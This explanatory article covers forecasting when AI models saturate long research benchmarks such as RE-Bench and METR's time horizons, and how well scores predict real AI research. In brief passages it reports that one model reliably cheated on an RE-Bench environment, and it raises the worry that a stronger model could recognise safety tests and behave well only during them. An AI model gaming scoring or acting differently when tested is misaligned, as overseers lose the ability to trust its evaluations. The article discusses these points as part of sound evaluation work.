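# Forecasting when AI models saturate long research benchmarks, and whether the results carry over to real AI research

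## Why long research benchmarks are used to forecast AI progress

Benchmarks are the usual way to measure progress in artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different models on the same work. In the 2010s, a typical benchmark task took a person a few seconds. Some newer benchmarks consist of research and engineering problems that take a human expert hours or days. Forecasters use scores on these long tasks to estimate when AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves.

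David Rein, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), described how benchmarks usually saturate in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually scores reach 100%, or stop a little short because some of the tasks contain errors. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Researchers move to a harder benchmark, but its scores have no common scale with the old ones. Rein said the problems models solved in 2025 were obviously harder than those of 2017, but people had only an impression of the difference.

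### An eight-hour task

One task in RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, is to repair a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the network, are in the wrong order. Engineers aren't told how the order changed, but they can look for patterns in the numbers, or retrain the network a little and see what improves. Rein estimates that a machine-learning engineer needs roughly eight hours to do decently well.

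A language model alone cannot attempt a long research task, because it only takes in and produces text. An agent is a model with tools and permission to act over many steps, so it can open files, run an experiment, read the result and try something else. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and trims the record to fit the amount of text the model can take in at once. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models in a plain scaffold that offered two standard ways of giving a computer commands and little else. A score measures the model and the scaffold together, so a poor scaffold can make a model look weaker than it is.

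To judge an agent's work, researchers need a human baseline, meaning the scores or completion times of human experts on the same task. The experts who attempted the RE-Bench problems were told to get the best result they could, so Kwa and colleagues rated every problem at eight hours and counted an agent's attempt as a success if it matched the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. Most of the other tasks in their study have a definite finish, so the baseline is the time a skilled person took to reach it. The study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The experts on the longer tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average.

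A program grades the agent's solutions. This makes it practical to run an agent on the same task many times, but restricts the benchmark to problems whose solutions a program can check. The tasks are also self-contained, because someone has already found the problem, written the instructions and decided what counts as success.

Forecasters prefer long tasks to merely difficult ones because difficulty for humans had become a poor guide to what models can do. By 2025 models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which very few people can do, but they often failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. Rein hoped that length would capture something closer to agency, the ability to carry a job through many steps that depend on one another, but called this an open area and did not want to claim too much for it. Kwa and colleagues offer some support for the idea. When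 they read through agents' attempts, newer models stood out partly because they adapted to their mistakes, whereas an older model would repeat the same failed command.

### What a time horizon is

This work produced a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model has an even chance of completing. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

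An even chance of success is an average across tasks of similar length, so a model may consistently succeed on some of them and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

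The time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long those tasks take humans. People often mistake it for how long an agent can run unattended, and a list of clarifications written for METR (2026) by one of the original paper's main authors addresses this mistake first. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. An agent that works all night and fails adds nothing to its horizon. Combining short tasks doesn't make a longer one either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them at once.

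A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR times experts who are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day's work for an experienced employee. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) accordingly defines the horizon by the human completion time "of software tasks". METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

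### Chronology

Researchers need a task suite to measure horizons. This is a collection of tasks, often from several benchmarks, that they run and analyse together. METR has repeatedly had to enlarge or replace its suite.

- **November 2024:** METR released RE-Bench, with its seven eight-hour research engineering problems.
- **March 2025:** Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.
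- **January 2026:** METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or TH1.1, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31.
- **Spring 2026:** TH1.1 reached its limit, with METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calling it "nearly saturated" and a notice of 8 May warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.
- **November 2026:** Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's next suite, TH2, which has far longer and more open-ended tasks.

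The warning about TH1.1 came just over three months after its release. That is a problem for forecasting, because a forecast of next year's horizon requires a benchmark that still works then.

### Why AI R&D attracts so much attention

AI R&D is the research and engineering that improves AI systems, such as designing experiments, writing training code and analysing results. Automating it could speed up later AI progress. Automating most bookkeeping, by comparison, might have a large effect on the economy but would not obviously make AI improve any faster.

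Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, describes a loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable models. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each step increases the next. The most disputed step is from labour to total effort, since AI research also needs computing power. Suppose AI produces ten times as many ideas for experiments, but the company's chips can still run only as many experiments as before. Choosing better among the ideas will help, but most of them will have to wait. Rein also raises the possibility that computing power or data could run short.

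There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the gain to AI's own contribution. Davidson reads this as ruling out the view that computing power would block any speed-up from the start. Computing power could still become the limit later.

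Rein gives two reasons to worry about a rapid acceleration. A single organisation could pull far ahead and gain a dangerous amount of power. The company's evidence that its models are safe could also go out of date, because a much stronger model might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, while staff were too hurried to notice.

Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide what protections their models need. The companies' safety policies set thresholds, or levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, for capabilities including the ability to automate AI R&D. Safeguards take time to build, so a company needs some warning before a model reaches a threshold. This is why there is interest in forecasts as well as in measurements of the current model.

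Benchmarks are only part of the evidence for these decisions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes risk assessments that also draw on real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks in this way before the model's release that month.

Rein acknowledges that the focus on software and machine learning is partly practical. Success in these fields is easier to check automatically than in fiction writing, for example. AI developers also concentrate on these fields, so the benchmarks are relevant to what companies are building but may overstate what the same models can do elsewhere.

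### Forecasting scores and forecasting research

Anyone who uses these benchmarks to forecast AI research has to work out both when models will solve the tasks and what that will mean for real research. It is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

If agents matched the human standard on two of the seven RE-Bench problems one year and on four the next, a forecaster might predict that they would match it on all seven within two more years. Checking the prediction would require only a new model and the same seven problems. The forecaster would not need to know anything about how an AI company works.

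If the prediction comes true and agents can reliably repair the network with the scrambled embeddings, an AI company might save a day of an engineer's time whenever that problem turns up. The benchmark score doesn't show how much this would speed up the company's research, because it doesn't measure how often such problems turn up, who notices them, whether the repair is worth the computing time, or how long a person spends checking it.

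Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was very rough (its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra could make and revise this forecast without settling how much faster AI research would go.

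It is still unclear how well benchmark results transfer, meaning how well they predict performance on real research work, and the evidence is mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations in November and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show time horizons on real work far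 below those that benchmark trends imply.

These results are compatible with METR's finding of a large speed-up at Anthropic, because a company can gain a great deal from agents that write and debug code while its staff still choose the directions and judge the output. But these results do mean that a given time horizon does not translate simply into a given research speed. In 2025, Rein's rule of thumb was that a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, would be reason for much more concern. Rein became less confident in this rule after a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%, and said METR did not yet have nearly as good an answer as it wanted.

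Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a related concern. If an AI needs five skills to improve itself without help, having four is very different from having all five, and a benchmark may test only four. Rein thought the concern legitimate. A partial answer was that performance on a sufficiently varied set of tasks should correlate with the skills those tasks leave out, though METR had not yet tested this on held-out tasks chosen to be of a different kind.

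## Choosing a benchmark and defining saturation

To show that a model cannot yet automate its research, a company needs tests that the model still fails. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous work by February 2026, so the company based its judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

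To predict when a benchmark will saturate, a forecaster has to choose the benchmark and specify exactly what event counts as saturation. People use "saturated" for at least four different events. On RE-Bench, one of these had happened by spring 2025, while another had still not happened in early 2026.

### The seven RE-Bench environments

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses RE-Bench as the starting point for a forecast of automated programmers because the tasks resemble work at leading AI companies, human experts have attempted them, and scores can go well above what most experts achieve.

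RE-Bench has seven environments, each consisting of a task and the computer, data and starting code for attempting it. In two, participants try to make code run faster, either a small program for a graphics chip or a script that fine-tunes a language model. In three others, they try to reduce a model's prediction error by repairing the network with the scrambled embeddings, building a language model without some of the standard operations, or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger run. The last two are scored by win rate. In one, participants fine-tune GPT-2, an old and small language model, to answer questions, and in the other they write a scaffold that helps a model solve contest problems in the programming language Rust.

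Seconds, prediction errors and win rates have no common unit, so METR normalises them. In each environment, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's strong reference solution scores 1. The benchmark score is the average across environments. Scores have no upper limit, because a solution can be better than the reference. For example, the fine-tuning script initially takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 94, but a Google model later reduced the time to 47 seconds.

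*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), a survey of predictions about AI progress, describes the experts as a mix of graduate students, applicants who had passed a screening test, and professionals, many of whom had recently worked at companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Even in this strong group, the median score was only 0.66 after eight hours. After two hours it was 0.05 according to Binksmith and colleagues, or 0.12 according to Lifland and Jurkovic. A score of 1 therefore represents much better work than a typical expert does in eight hours.

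### Best-of-k scoring

Under best-of-k scoring, an agent makes k attempts, each from a clean start, and only the highest score counts. A total budget of 32 hours allows 16 attempts of two hours, or four of eight. Best-of-k scoring can make an unreliable agent look strong. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a good solution on each attempt, it has a 56% chance of finding at least one in 16 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 128.

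Whether it is fair to count only the best of k attempts depends on what a person doing the same job could see. In most RE-Bench environments, people and agents can check their own scores as they work, so picking the best attempt takes no extra information. Binksmith and colleagues therefore accepted best-of-k scores on RE-Bench. They rejected them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because a working engineer can't see the hidden tests that decide whether a repair is correct. As a result, they did not count OpenAI's o3 score of 71.7%, which came from the best of five attempts.

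Unlike the other RE-Bench environments, the one about predicting settings for a larger training run hides the score. An agent that guesses 16 times will probably get lucky once but won't know which guess to submit. Lifland and Jurkovic left this environment out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) kept it and used the average attempt instead of the best one.

Wijk and colleagues applied best-of-k to human experts as well as agents, and found that agents gained less from additional time. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

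In late 2024, the best agent result was 0.61, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task. Binksmith and colleagues estimate that this cost about $1,300, compared with about $1,500 for eight hours of a median expert's time. The agent and the expert were therefore already close in cost for a given quality of work.

### Where RE-Bench stands now

The experts led at first, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, with a total of 32 hours, had passed the median expert across five of the environments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the reference solutions in November 2025, with an average score of 1.04. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's test results from February, gives a score of 1.27 for the model in Deep Think mode.

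Google used a version of best-of-k for Gemini 3 Pro. It ran 24 two-hour attempts at each task, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. The resulting best-of-16 estimate depends less on a single lucky run than the best score from one set of 16 attempts would.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles pass rates for single attempts from the logs METR published with its time horizon work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 was second at 62%, and GPT-5 was fifth at 38%. If the pass mark is the one Kwa and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 could match the average eight-hour expert almost every time, whereas o4-mini, which passed 18% of the time, had needed many attempts to do so.

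The 97% pass rate shows that Opus 4.6 was reliable, but not how good its best solutions were. A solution that just reaches the pass mark and one that runs twice as fast as the reference each count as one pass, so a 97% pass rate is not the same as a normalised score of 0.97.

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench mainly to rule out that a model could speed up AI progress much. The benchmark covers a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to have that ability. Google judged that its own score of 1.27 was still below the level at which it would issue a warning about a model's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

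### Four definitions of saturation

The easiest definition to satisfy is that AI matches the average expert, who scores 0.66 on RE-Bench. With best-of-k and 32 hours, agents reached that score by spring 2025, at least on five environments. If an agent has to match the average expert on nearly every attempt, the threshold was not reached until February 2026, with Opus 4.6. Headlines that AI has "reached human level" usually omit at least one of the details that matter, which are the model, the number of attempts and the required reliability.

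Matching the best expert is harder to define, because it depends on who counts as the best expert. The 90th percentile of eight-hour attempts was 1.22, and taking the best of eight attempts gives 1.27. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the first figure and equalled the second in February 2026, but the comparison is loose because Google had left two environments out of its earlier tests. Lifland and Jurkovic set their bar at 1.5, well above Gemini's score. They thought the single best person would average about that across the tasks, and projected that AI would reach it in 2026.

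Another definition places saturation at the highest score the tasks allow. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, faulty tasks set this limit. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites analyses that found errors in 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, and some people suspected that faulty tests were already holding models back. Epoch AI doubts this, partly because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a model that saw the accepted fix in its training data could pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes.

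RE-Bench has no answer key, so the corresponding limit is the best solution anyone could write. Estimates for each environment range from 1.25 to 2.53, and Epoch AI averages them to 1.82. Binksmith and colleagues estimate that a person could reach 1.5 to 1.8 in a week and around 2.0 with unlimited time. By this definition, RE-Bench was not saturated in February 2026, when the best normalised score was about 70% of Epoch's maximum. Faults in RE-Bench tend to raise scores instead of capping them. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped the environment that forbids certain operations because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not found instructions that stopped it.

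The last definition depends on whether the benchmark still separates the best models. It doesn't use the theoretical maximum or human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to permit. If the top models are indistinguishable but far below that limit, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A new kind of model could make a stagnated benchmark useful again.

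They turn this into a number between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best model's score and n the number of test items. The calculation is:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the gap that chance alone might produce, and R is the actual gap divided by SE. If the top five models are nearly tied, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. The formula uses √n instead of the usual n because, with n, benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items would hardly ever appear saturated.

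With RE-Bench's pass rates (s₁ = 0.974, s₅ = 0.382) and n = 7, the formula gives an SE of 0.31, an R of about 1.9 and an index of 0.03. By this measure, RE-Bench was far from saturated in early 2026, because Opus 4.6 was so far ahead of the other models. But the gap of 59 percentage points between s₁ and s₅ is slightly below the roughly 62 needed for significance at the 95% level. The calculation overstates the noise, since METR ran each model many times, but seven tasks are very few for ranking models.

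The pass rates would saturate once five models all passed nearly every time. This has probably happened, since several companies have released stronger models since February, though Stanford AIMS Lab's table does not include them. The same models' normalised scores could still differ substantially, so whether RE-Bench is saturated in this sense depends on which of its two scores a forecaster uses.

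The index measures only how close together the top scores are, and Akhtar and colleagues estimate the limit using the best observed score, so a benchmark on which every model fails equally badly also gets a high index. They acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, four leading models scored between 79.6% and 80.8% in February 2026, which is too close to rank them but probably some way below the ceiling.

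### Which benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index for 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, as expected, since more items mean less noise. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret test data, which is too few to conclude much. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly the number of items counts in the index, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

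This suggests that a forecaster should prefer a benchmark with many tasks and a high ceiling. That is hard to achieve with long research tasks, because each one needs hours of expert time for a baseline. RE-Bench's designers accepted a small number of tasks so that they could get a good human comparison. It also helps to check whether anyone has reviewed the benchmark for faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its October benchmark reviews, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

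Several other benchmarks cover parts of AI R&D. The table gives launch scores for MLE-bench and PaperBench, which are useful as the start of a trend but too old to show how much room for improvement remains.

| Benchmark | What an agent has to do | Human reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (OpenAI, 2024) | Enter 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle | Medal cut-offs on the human leaderboards | Medals in 16.9% of competitions (o1-preview, October 2024) |
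| PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025) | Replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | PhD-level researchers scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours | 21% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2025) |
| CORE-Bench (Princeton, 2024) | Reproduce the results of 90 papers using the original code | No human score; the target is the output of the original code | 95% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025, after corrections to the grading) |
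| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | Fix 500 reported problems in Python software | Repairs that the software's maintainers accepted | 80.8% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

Scores on CORE-Bench are close to the ceiling. PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write the code itself. Newer benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's InnovationEval, are designed to be closer to research as a whole. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) summarises the early evidence from InnovationEval as "No".

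### Writing a question that can be resolved

Forecasters have already tried to write a precise question about RE-Bench. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* copied its rules from Binksmith and colleagues' survey. It allowed any scaffold and any number of attempts, provided that the AI had no unfair advantage over the experts and cost no more than paying a person to do equally good work. Scores inflated by training on the test material could be adjusted or disqualified. The rules also specified which source would settle the question and how to treat a score that fell exactly on a boundary.

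Even these rules left gaps. The question was about all seven environments, but the survey was resolved using Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which covered only five. Google reported 1.04 for the same model, so the answer to a question about whether AI would reach 1.1 would have depended on which figure was used. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but neither had a published result.

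"Five of the seven" can also refer to different sets of environments. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped one environment because of luck and one because of cheating. Google dropped the two that need internet access. Their sets have only three environments in common, and the ceilings differ so much between environments that a score of 1.5 on one set is not equivalent to 1.5 on the other.

A question for 2027 could close these gaps by fixing the details in advance. It could use Lifland and Jurkovic's bar of 1.5, Google's division of the 32 hours, and a spending limit of $10,000 per environment, which is roughly what Binksmith and colleagues estimate for eight expert attempts. It also needs a rule for the case where nobody publishes a full set of results. The simplest is to resolve the question as "no", but forecasters then have to allow for the chance that a capable model exists and nobody tests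 it. The question might read:

> Will a publicly available AI system average at least 1.50 across the seven original RE-Bench environments by 31 December 2027? In each environment, METR's original starting solution scores 0 and its original reference solution scores 1. The system gets 16 two-hour attempts per environment, with the same hardware and internet access as the human experts. It may spend at most $10,000 per environment on model use and chip rental. It may use any scaffold the developer publishes, but must use the same one throughout. The system's score in each environment is that of its best attempt, except in the environment where the score is hidden, which uses the average of all attempts. Two reviewers from outside the developer read every attempt that contributes to the result. Any attempt that tampers with the scoring, copies a leaked solution or breaks the task's rules scores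 0. The question resolves "yes" if METR or the developer publishes all seven scores and the reviewers' findings by the deadline and the unrounded average is at least 1.50, and "no" otherwise.

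## Projecting when a benchmark score reaches its ceiling

To put a probability on a question like this, a forecaster would probably start by plotting the best RE-Bench score at each date and extending the trend. But the score has an upper limit, and trends flatten as they approach one.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

Suppose the best model scores 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark in five successive years. Extrapolating these scores in a straight line would underestimate progress at low scores and overestimate it near the ceiling. A line through the first two scores predicts 19% for the third year, when the actual score is 50%. A line through the third and fourth scores predicts 130% for the fifth year, which is above the maximum possible score.

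These scores closely follow an S-shaped curve called the logistic. Benchmarks tend to produce this shape because their tasks vary in difficulty. If a few tasks are easy, most are middling and a few are very hard, a steadily improving model gains slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The formula is:

score at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score is halfway to it, and k sets the speed. Rearranging the equation gives ln(score / (L − score)) = k(t − t₀), so a forecaster can draw a straight line through the transformed score on the left (the log-odds), but not through the score itself. In the example, the log-odds rise by between 2.2 and 2.4 every year, which is close to a straight line.

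The transformation requires a value for the ceiling L, and early scores contain very little information about it. Suppose a benchmark's best score is 0.2 one year and 0.6 the next. Logistic curves with ceilings of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5 can all pass through both points. Halfway between them, the curves give scores of 0.358, 0.362 and 0.364, and no research benchmark is precise enough to tell these apart. But the first curve reaches 1.5 about 17 months after the second score, the second curve takes 27 months, and the third never reaches it.

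### The RE-Bench projection in AI 2027

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI models would saturate RE-Bench. They published the forecast alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress surges. The best score at the time was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with best-of-k scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record score at each date, allowing models 16 hours per task. They set the curve's floor at 0 and, because nobody knew the ceiling, drew it at random from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on 2.0, whose standard deviation was 0.25. The curve reached their saturation threshold of 1.5 "sometime in 2026".

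The assumed ceiling looks high. When the forecasters averaged the estimated ceilings published with RE-Bench, they got 1.67. They found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by around half a year, so a ceiling of 1.67 would have delayed it by about eight months. In December 2025 they added that the forecast is this insensitive to the ceiling only within the range they had considered. This qualification is important because the date moves later without limit as the ceiling falls towards 1.5. Their distribution gives the ceiling about a 2% chance of being below 1.5, in which case the curve never reaches the saturation threshold.

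The 80% interval on Jurkovic and Lifland's graph reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warned readers not to take it as their actual view. Jurkovic's own 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Both expected progress to be slightly slower than the fitted curve, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. But they thought another paper's forecast of a score of 1 in 2027 was too conservative.

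### How the projection turned out

They were right about the other paper, since Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 in November 2025. Their own date is harder to judge. The highest published score appears to be Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27, from February 2026. Companies have since released much stronger models, and one may well be capable of 1.5, but nobody seems to have published such a score.

The available scores are consistent with the projection. With the same ceiling of 2.0, a logistic curve through the scores of 0.61 in November 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026 reaches 1.5 around August 2026. With a ceiling of 1.67, it reaches 1.5 around November. The lower ceiling now delays the date by three months instead of eight, because the newer score is much further along the curve. This is only a rough check, as the two scores come from different sets of environments and different time budgets.

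Human forecasters expected a longer wait. The forecasting site Metaculus asked when an AI would reach a score of 1.5, in a companion question to its *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025). The 50 people who answered had a central estimate of July 2027, with a range from October 2026 to September 2028.

Logistic projections can miss badly, as one does for RE-Bench's other measure, the pass rate for single attempts. In Stanford AIMS Lab's table, the record rose from 9% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19% for o3, 44% for Grok 4, 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A logistic curve fitted to these five records predicts about 70% for February 2026 and 97% in early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% in February 2026, about a year early. A few more failed runs would have noticeably shortened that gap, because small differences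 in score near the top of the curve correspond to many months. Even so, a single model release took the record most of the way from 62% to 100%.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark provides only a handful of record scores, and many of them are near the bottom or the top, where they are least informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, related by:

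expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

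Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare other models on a single scale. An old model and a new one may never have been tested on the same benchmark, but a third model may have been tested on an easy benchmark with the old one and a hard benchmark with the new one. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. They then searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

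The fit uses no dates, so the roughly linear rise in the capability of record-setting models over time is a finding, not an assumption. From 2023 onwards, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A difference of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dropping random sets of benchmarks hardly changed the estimate, but adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, it rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards.

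### The latest trend

In October 2025, Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same method to new results as they come in. It uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's latest published trend, based on data from 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for earlier kinds of model was 6 points a year. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 0.84 units on the original scale, so 14 points a year is about 0.59 units a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues found.

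The trend has been tested once. The line Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026 predicts a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, which is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart caution in *The Epoch Brief* that this is only one data point. Epoch AI had also changed how it calculates the index in the meantime (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The change moved scores by only about one point on average, but individual scores can move more between publications. Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, then 169 in November.

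A straight line may not be the right way to extend the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions against later data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures of capability. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the analysis could not determine a precise growth rate.

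In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the data down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread. In this breakdown, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025 from a slightly higher starting rate. If this is right, the trend of 14 points a year largely reflects OpenAI's progress, and it could be steeper while Anthropic leads.

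### From a growth rate to a date

Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark with an α of 4. To score 95%, a model needs σ(4(C − D)) = 0.95, which means C − D = ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 4, or about 0.74 units. At 0.55 units a year, that takes 1.3 years, and the confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of 1.1 to 1.6 years. The slope, α, matters even more, since an α of 2 would double the wait to 2.7 years and an α of 8 would cut it to eight months.

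Now suppose that 5% of the tasks are broken, so that even a correct solution fails. The expected score becomes 0.95 × σ(4(C − D)), which approaches 95% as the model becomes more capable but never reaches it. The table shows the wait in both cases, starting from a measured score of 50%.

| Target score | No broken tasks | 5% of tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 15 months |
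| 94% | 15 months | 24 months |
| 95% | 16 months | Never |
| 99% | 25 months | Never |

The broken tasks make almost no difference until the score is high. They delay a score of 80% by only a month, which nobody would notice. The delay then keeps growing, and someone who didn't know about the faults might conclude that AI progress had slowed.

Epoch AI corrects for this in an index it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It subtracts the score that guessing would earn from the measured score, then divides by the gap between the guessing score and the highest achievable one. With 5% of tasks broken and no credit for guessing, a measured score of 90% becomes 94.7%. The correction is easy, but it requires a good estimate of how many tasks are broken, and usually someone has to inspect them.

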